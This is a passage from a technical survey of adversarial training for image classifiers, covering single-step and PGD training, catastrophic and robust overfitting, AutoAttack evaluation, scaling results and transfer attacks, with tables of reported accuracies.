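The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate on single-step examples computed from its own weights as on clean images. Examples computed from Inception v4 caused a higher error rate, 36.3%, even though the attacker had not used the target's weights. Adversarial training reduced the error rate by only 7.5 percentage points on these transferred examples, compared with 43 points in the white-box test.

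The result is consistent with the rule that the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. A white-box attack that took a random step before the gradient step produced a 64.8% error rate, far higher than the transfer attack did. On the trained network it also beat an attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than a gradient first step.

Further measurements showed that training had weakened the attack itself, as the degenerate minimum would predict. One gradient step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary network, but 7% on the trained network. The gradients had not shrunk, since their average length was 0.17 on the trained network and 0.10 on the ordinary one. Examples made on the trained network also caused Inception v4 to err on fewer images, 31.1% compared with 39.2% for examples made on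 the ordinary Inception v3.

Mądry and colleagues saw a more extreme failure on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Their wide network, trained on FGSM examples, had an accuracy of 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its PGD result was slightly worse than that of the same network with ordinary training, which had an accuracy of 3.5%.

### Label leaking

FGSM raised the accuracy from 90.3% to 95.1%, which is odd because it is meant to cause errors. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, which changes the image in a simple, predictable way. They believed that the network learns to recognise this change and reads the correct class from it. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label or when it took many steps. They therefore advised against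 using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) challenged this explanation, because its networks showed the effect even when the attack had no access to the true labels. The paper describes label leaking as a natural result of single-step training, with the step moving the image in a direction that lowers the loss over a certain range of ε. In the one-pixel example above, FGSM lowers the loss in this way, from 1 on the clean image to 0.1. Both mechanisms may operate, but a curved loss surface can produce the effect without any label being hidden in the change.

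### Which kind of training "remains vulnerable"?

Tramèr and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial training "remains vulnerable to black-box attacks". This finding is about "this form of adversarial training", meaning training on single-step examples, although the sentence seems to cover PGD training too when read alone. The ImageNet networks behind the finding were all trained on single-step examples. Tramèr and colleagues credit Mądry and colleagues with showing that training can give white-box robustness if its examples come close to maximising the loss.

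In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that their results had been superseded by other researchers' work, which scaled multi-step training to ImageNet and produced networks with "plausible and non-negligible robustness" to white-box attacks. They described multi-step training as the state of the art for a fixed type of perturbation, against both white-box and black-box attackers. The 2017 experiments are therefore evidence that single-step training can fail against transfer attacks, but they do not show that PGD training does.

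### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the network's weights influence the attack used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the training examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network cannot lower its loss on those examples by distorting its own gradients. For each batch, the training program picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones and replaces half of the images with Step-LL examples generated on it.

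For the black-box test, the researchers made examples on three networks that had played no part in training. They used five attack methods, including PGD, and recorded the worst error:

| Training of Inception v3 | Clean error | Own single-step examples | Worst black-box error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |

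Ensemble training made the network worse against its own single-step examples but better against transferred ones, which mattered more for black-box robustness. A larger network, Inception ResNet v2, did better still, and its highest black-box error was 27.0%. It came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences. But the white-box random-step and iterative attacks still caused about as many errors as they had after single-step training.

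The black-box robustness of ensemble adversarial training did not last either. Tramèr and colleagues had proved a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but only for attacks not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. Researchers soon built stronger ones, for example by adding momentum to the attack steps or by varying the image while computing gradients. In 2020, an attack by Wu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the Inception ResNet v2 network to 22%, and no other network in the comparison did better. Ensemble training still helped somewhat against the new attacks, but far less than the original black-box results had suggested.

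### Random starts make single-step training work, up to a point

If a random step helps an attacker get past the sharp curvature of the loss near an input, training with that step might also make a network more robust. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, and the trained network classified over 90% of the random-step examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made single-step training work by changing the sizes of the steps. They started from a random point in the allowed box, took one gradient step of size 1.25ε and clipped the result back to the box. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the trained model reached 46.06% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with 0.00% when training started each step from the original image.

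Single-step training made small MNIST networks robust even to attacks that PGD might miss. Wong and colleagues showed this with an exact verification method, which checks every allowed change to an image instead of searching for a harmful one. At ε = 0.1, it confirmed that 96.8% of images were safe after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The method could not handle larger values of ε or larger networks.

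Using one gradient step instead of several accounts for only a small part of the reported saving in time. Wong and colleagues used single-step training to bring a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in about six minutes, while the original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. The rest of the saving came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which speed up any training. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes. When it ran for longer, it reached 50.69%, more than four points above the best single-step result.

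### Catastrophic overfitting

When single-step training fails, it is usually through what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains robustness for many passes through the data and then loses it almost at once. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which this happened around the 23rd pass. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A defender who monitored only FGSM accuracy would therefore see what looked like a large improvement.

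Wong and colleagues raised the final accuracy of plain FGSM training under attack from 0.00% to 38.86% by stopping early. They tested one batch with a five-step PGD attack after each pass through the training data and stopped when accuracy dropped. Random starts allow training with larger perturbation limits before accuracy collapses, but they don't prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts worked on CIFAR-10 up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Even two-step PGD training collapsed at large enough limits.

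Wong and colleagues suspected that one-step training fails because its perturbations lack variety. FGSM from the original image moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network trains on almost no smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD and moving every example to a corner of the allowed box. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety was not essential.

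A random start may help because it shortens the average perturbation, and the single step relies on a linear approximation that is more accurate over short distances. When both methods were stopped early, plain FGSM using a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as the random-start method (45.35% against 45.60%).

To track how the loss surface changed, they also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. In a tiny network with only four filters, a single filter was responsible. It had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

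### Later explanations and fixes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes faster methods that adjust the step size, improve the starting point or add other penalties. FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), starts each attack from perturbations saved during earlier passes. N-FGSM uses larger random noise and omits the clipping.

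You and Lee replace the loss with an upper bound computed from the clean loss and the change in the class scores. This improved the robustness of existing methods and smoothed their loss surfaces. However, the bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, so it does not guarantee robustness against worse ones.

Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share, but this loss could be either a cause or an effect of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger planted in its training images. This comparison is close to Kurakin and colleagues' account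 of label leaking.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse much more finely, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The collapse was not visible under three-step PGD, where accuracy rose to 86%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights removed about 70% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the masked state because the move barely changes the training loss.

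The 7.5% figure understates how much the training loss changed. Training used label smoothing, which trains the network toward less than full confidence in the correct class. With the setting used here, even a perfect prediction has a loss of about 1.4, while spreading the probability evenly over ten classes gives 2.3. A change of 7.5% is therefore roughly a sixth of that range, which still contrasts sharply with the drop in robustness.

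### Single-step training in 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training schedules, without extra data. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for some of these methods and for Pan's later method. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. LIET and NuAT are single-step methods with added penalties.

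| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
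| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The second row is the fairer comparison because it uses weight averaging, as the single-step methods do. Compared with that row, the best single-step methods roughly tie with PGD and take about half the time or less. They are less dependable, though. NuAT nearly matches PGD on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind on the harder datasets.

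The benchmark also hides some collapses, because it scores each run at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM therefore gets 37.28% instead of nearly zero. This selection can also pick a checkpoint with masked gradients. The method ELLE averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, and its AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs.

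Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Pan notes that, with so few runs, this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53% with the reset. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. The networks that stayed robust showed no sign of the masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found, since AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack caused no errors beyond those that the gradient-based attacks had already caused.

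## How much white-box robustness does PGD training give?

In 2017, PGD training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under white-box PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. The best networks trained on the same principle now reach about 75% under a harder test with the same perturbation limit. Most of that gain came from better training losses, far more data and larger networks. Other apparent gains shrank or vanished when researchers attacked the networks more carefully.

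### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks with several white-box attacks. The table shows accuracy on all test images, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attack in the last row replaces cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which measures the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

| White-box attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
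|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

An ordinary MNIST network of the same design was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% accurate under FGSM. PGD training therefore barely reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, and the strongest attack made the PGD-trained network misclassify only about one digit in ten. Much of this success was specific to MNIST, because the threshold the network learned would erase most of the detail in a colour photograph, which has pixels of every brightness. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

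### Network capacity

Larger networks were both more accurate and more robust. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider:

| Training | Width | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Ten times wider | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Ten times wider | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

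With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images but by only 2.1 points under PGD. The wide network fit its attacked training images almost perfectly. Its average loss on them corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class, compared with about 33% for the standard network. This robustness carried over poorly to attacked images it had never seen, and later progress came largely from closing that gap.

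### What AutoAttack does

Poorly chosen settings in a PGD test make a network look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to check that their attacks had converged and to use several kinds of attack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to follow this advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

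Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, it tests whether the loss is still rising. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

One APGD run maximises cross-entropy, which can fail on a very confident network. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The loss is about 0.02. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change any prediction, but the probability of the correct class would be so close to 1 that the computer would round the loss and its gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

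The other APGD run uses a loss that avoids this problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the class scores:

DLR = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, this loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive when the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which has a slightly different denominator and pushes the image towards up to nine wrong classes, one at a time.

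The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves to a nearby point on it, while staying close to the original image. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. The last component, Square Attack, uses only the class scores, so it can succeed against some networks whose gradients don't help an attacker.

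### How fixed PGD tests overstate robustness

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models and found nearly all of them less robust than the original papers had reported. The drop was smaller for PGD-trained networks than for many other defences. The released version of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network had 47.0% accuracy under PGD and 44.0% under AutoAttack, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples, but most of the reported robustness was real.

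The same thing still happens to new defences. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared small modules added to a network to suppress or rescale its internal signals, including their own module, A3. All the networks below are ResNet-18s, PGD-trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
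|---|---|---|---|
| No added module | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

All three modules improve robustness as measured by 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS make the network slightly less robust, and A3's gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.0. Much of the difference for A3 comes from the choice of loss. When Gonçalves and colleagues attacked the A3 network using the Carlini-Wagner loss, its accuracy was 52.33%, more than six points lower than under PGD. The plain network's accuracy differed by less than a point between the two attacks. A3 seems to make a network harder to attack through cross-entropy without improving its overall robustness as much.

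For networks without such additions, a well-chosen PGD attack is nearly as effective as AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, reports that the gap is usually about one point for 40-step PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss. PGD also takes much less compute, so researchers still use it for the hundreds of measurements they make during development.

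Some researchers have also studied the path PGD takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD on three small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples with ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
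| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

In the published curves, which come from attacks at ε = 0.1, the average loss rose almost identically on the two PGD-trained networks and ended at 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. Similar curves are to be expected, because the networks' accuracies at that limit differ by only 2.3 points. Durgule instead compares the curves with the accuracies at ε = 0.2, which differ by 60 points, and concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. Because this comparison mixes two limits, the experiment is better evidence that a test at one limit gives little information about robustness at a larger one.

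Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive attack steps. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, yet the second network was more robust to PGD. Poorly aligned gradients had accompanied the collapse of single-step training, but the network trained at ε = 0.2 still reached 68% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and three restarts. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, which might have found errors that these PGD runs missed.

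### The TRADES loss

Plain PGD training uses only the altered images, so a network can improve on them at the expense of clean ones. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the two aims. For one image, its loss is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities, p, is from another, q. The divergence is the sum of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes i, and it equals zero when the lists match. The attacker now searches for the change to x that shifts the network's output most, whether or not the output was correct.

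Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.11. The divergence between the two outputs is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With β = 5, the second term adds 1.13 to the loss, so training mostly pushes the weights towards making the output stable. A lower β puts more emphasis on accuracy on clean images.

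The best value of β, the weight on stability, depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied β for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and relates each patch to the others. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% on clean images and from 71.22% to 70.69% under AutoAttack. Earlier work on WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that dominated this research, had found β = 5 to be best.

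### Robust overfitting

After a certain point in PGD training, usually soon after a cut in the learning rate, accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The network learns details of its training images that do not help with new ones. Ordinary networks, by contrast, usually continue to improve on test images during long training, or at least do not get much worse. Robust overfitting also differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training because it is gradual and does not depend on masked gradients.

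The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wu and colleagues describe a common procedure that sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after each pass through the data, and keeps the weights that did best. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) also lists weight averaging and tuned data augmentation, which shows the network cropped, flipped or otherwise varied images. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging improved PGD training by about six points on CIFAR-10.

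### Extra and generated data

If a network fits its training images too closely, more images should help. In 2019, researchers added unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 training and obtained a network with 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Suitable photographs are limited, so later researchers used image generators such as diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce as many new images of cats, trucks and the dataset's other classes as the defender wants.

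Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each batch, drawing on a pool of 50 million. They trained the same vision transformer each time and tested it with 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Share of generated images | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training on generated images raised accuracy under attack by up to 17 points, and a network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. The gain would probably be smaller for a convolutional network, because transformers are especially prone to overfitting on small datasets. With this much data, Wu and colleagues no longer needed early stopping and used the final weights.

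Longer training then also improved robustness. The smaller transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000.

### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For generated images of perfect quality, two of the three formulas they tried take the form

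loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). More weights reduce the first term and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. Both B and E are larger for lower-quality images, so poor images slow the improvement and raise the minimum loss.

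The formulas implied that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million weights with as much computation as the previous best approach had used for a network of 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a percentage point higher than the larger one. Their largest network, WideResNet-94-16, has 94 layers at 16 times the standard width. Trained with more computation, on 500 million examples, it set a record of 73.71% under AutoAttack and reached 93.68% on clean images.

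Under the fitted formula, accuracy levels off at about 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹. Extrapolating across nine powers of ten is unreliable, and the formula applies only to this family of networks and this training method. The estimate is still a strong reason to think that scale alone will not solve the problem, because the computation would be impractical even if the estimate were far off.

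### Images that no longer fit their label

The ceiling might also reflect a flaw in the test, which assumes that no change within ε alters what the picture shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their record network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and stated their confidence.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of these images correctly. If they also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers then judged an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. Some had become too unclear to recognise, but for 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the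 people gave the same wrong answer. One attack on a picture of a horse led people to see a different animal.

The study therefore gives two estimates of the problem. People misclassified just under 10% of the attacked test set, while the stricter rule classed 7.3% of it as invalid. Some of the human errors were not caused by the attack, since the same people misclassified more than 10% of the clean versions of the 2,629 images. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The three judges, all from the research team, were also a small and unusual sample. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

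Deceptive images still affect how to read the scores, because a network that keeps the original label is not obviously right if a change within 8/255 can turn a picture of one animal into a convincing picture of another. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the record network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. About a fifth of the valid images therefore remained open to attack, so the flaw in the test explains only part of the shortfall.

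Robust networks also disagree with people about images that no attacker has altered in this way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently chose different classes. Sixty people then picked one of the two classes for each picture. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, partly because of the study's design, since a person who agreed with one classifier necessarily disagreed with the other. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

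### Progress on ImageNet

ImageNet results started lower and rose faster. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.61% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, and 34.62% for a smaller transformer, ViT-B. Training lasted only ten passes through the data to save time. Reznik and colleagues list a ViT-B with 49.7% at the same limit, after 300 passes with stronger augmentation. This model was trained against three-step PGD instead of the five-step PGD used in 2022, so longer and more varied training more than made up for the weaker attack. The 49.7% comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about plus or minus three points.

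Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to a network's architecture also had a large effect on robustness, especially changes to its first stage. Vision transformers normally begin by cutting the image into separate blocks. Replacing this step with a few convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, improved robustness.

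The largest gain in robustness came from scaling up the model and its training data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, they ran most of the training on images of 112 by 112 pixels with one-step PGD, followed by a much shorter stage at 224 by 224 pixels with three-step PGD. In trials with a smaller transformer, using three steps in the first stage doubled that stage's computation but left accuracy under 20-step PGD at 52.5%. Using one step in the final stage lowered accuracy to 50.6%. Most of the training can therefore use one-step PGD if the final stage uses a stronger attack. The billion-weight model reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record.

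### The best results in 2026

The leading entries on RobustBench are adversarially trained networks with a filter added afterward. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserted this filter before each of a network's activation functions, such as ReLU. The filter replaces any internal value close to its average with the average and leaves other values unchanged. If a value averages 2 and the filter's width is 0.25, everything between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2. Small variations near the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

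The filter raised WideResNet-94-16, the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised Swin-L, a large transformer, from 59.56% to 62.12%. Some of this gain could be gradient masking, because the filter has no slope around the average. Amini and colleagues add the filter after training because they note that the missing slope is an obstacle to training with it in place. Square Attack partly guards against masking, but an attack designed for this filter would be a stronger check.

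In July 2026, these entries were still at the top of RobustBench, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, and the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Two results published elsewhere belong beside them:

| Model | Test | Year | AutoAttack accuracy | Misclassified under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 2024 | 75.28% | 24.7% |
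| Vision transformer of Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 2025 | 74.97% | 25.0% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 2024 | 62.12% | 37.9% |
| Billion-weight transformer of Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 2024 | 71.0% | 29.0% |

The two CIFAR-10 results differ by 31 images in 10,000, too few to call one model more robust. Both are far above 53.44%, the average for the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined under the ℓ∞ limit. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 46.69%.

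The last column includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and AutoAttack fools it on about 20% of those. Swin-L with MeanSparse classifies 78.8% of clean images correctly, and AutoAttack fools it on about 21% of those. These rates are lower bounds on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

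## Do adversarial examples made on other models fool PGD-trained networks?

Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks rarely fool PGD-trained ones. Examples made on another PGD-trained network succeed far more often, though less often than a good white-box attack. The choice of surrogate (the network used to make the examples) therefore matters more than the choice of attack method when the target is PGD-trained.

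### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two networks trained for the same task tend to have related gradients, so a change that raises the loss of one often raises the loss of the other. For a small change, the target's loss rises by about the sum, over all pixel values, of the slope times the change. In a white-box FGSM step, every term in the sum is positive. A transfer attacker has only the surrogate's slopes. Where the two networks' slopes have the same sign, the term is still positive, and where they differ, it is negative. If the signs agree for a share p of the pixel values, with each value weighted by the size of the target's slope, then

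rise in the target's loss ≈ (2p − 1) × rise under the white-box step

If p is 0.5, the value expected by chance, the loss does not rise. If p is 0.6, the transferred step achieves a fifth of the white-box rise. That may be enough to fool an ordinary network, because a white-box step often goes far past the boundary between classes. It is less likely to be enough against a PGD-trained network, where a white-box step has a much smaller margin.

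Mądry and colleagues trained two ordinary copies of one network on MNIST from different random weights and found that the copies' gradients at the same digit were somewhat correlated. PGD examples made on the first copy lowered the second copy's accuracy from 99.2% to 26.0%. When they trained both copies on FGSM examples, the gradients were much less correlated and the second copy kept 54.1% accuracy. But FGSM training can also mask gradients, so the lower correlation may partly reflect distorted gradients on the first copy.

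Networks have similar gradients partly because they learn the same patterns from the same data. According to one theory, ordinary networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but people do not notice. An attacker who disrupts such a pattern on the surrogate also disrupts it for every other network that uses it. PGD training reduces a network's reliance on patterns that a change within ε can reverse. An attack on an ordinary surrogate would then use most of its allowed change on patterns that a PGD-trained target does not use. Two PGD-trained networks would still share the patterns that are harder to reverse.

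Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer. By their count, only two rest on studies that attacked PGD-trained networks. The studies behind five others attacked only undefended networks, and those behind the remaining three attacked networks trained on FGSM examples.

### How attackers improve transfer

PGD searches for changes to the input that increase the surrogate's loss, and these changes can exploit features that no other network shares. Attacks designed for transfer search for changes that do not depend on such features.

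One approach is momentum, which MI-FGSM adds to PGD. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

g(t) = μ · g(t−1) + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, and dividing by it makes each gradient count equally regardless of its size. The factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept, and its usual value of 1 keeps all of it. Suppose the rescaled slopes for one pixel value over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. Plain PGD would reverse direction at the third step, but the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so MI-FGSM keeps moving the pixel value the same way. A brief reversal is more likely than a persistent direction to be specific to the surrogate.

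Another approach is to vary the input. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and Admix blends in a little of other images. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, which is roughly equivalent to averaging over slightly shifted copies of the image. This averaging removes changes that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels.

Attackers can also use several surrogates and raise their combined loss, assuming that an example that fools many networks will probably fool another. GHOST and LGV imitate such an ensemble with less computation by creating variants of a single network. GHOST randomly changes the network's internal connections, while LGV trains the network further at a high learning rate and saves its weights along the way. BASES uses an ensemble of separate networks and queries the target to learn how much weight to give each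 one, so it combines a transfer attack with a query attack.

### The surrogate's own training

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255 to make adversarial examples on networks that differed in width and training, then tested them on independently trained target networks. The table gives the accuracy of two wide targets on all test images. Before any attack, the normally trained target had 95.2% accuracy and the PGD-trained one had 87.3%.

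| Network used to make the examples | Ordinary target | PGD-trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard width | 10.9% | 86.4% |
| Ordinary, wide | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| FGSM-trained, wide | 51.3% | 86.3% |
| PGD-trained, standard width | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| PGD-trained, wide | 79.7% | 64.2% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 4.1% | 50.0% |

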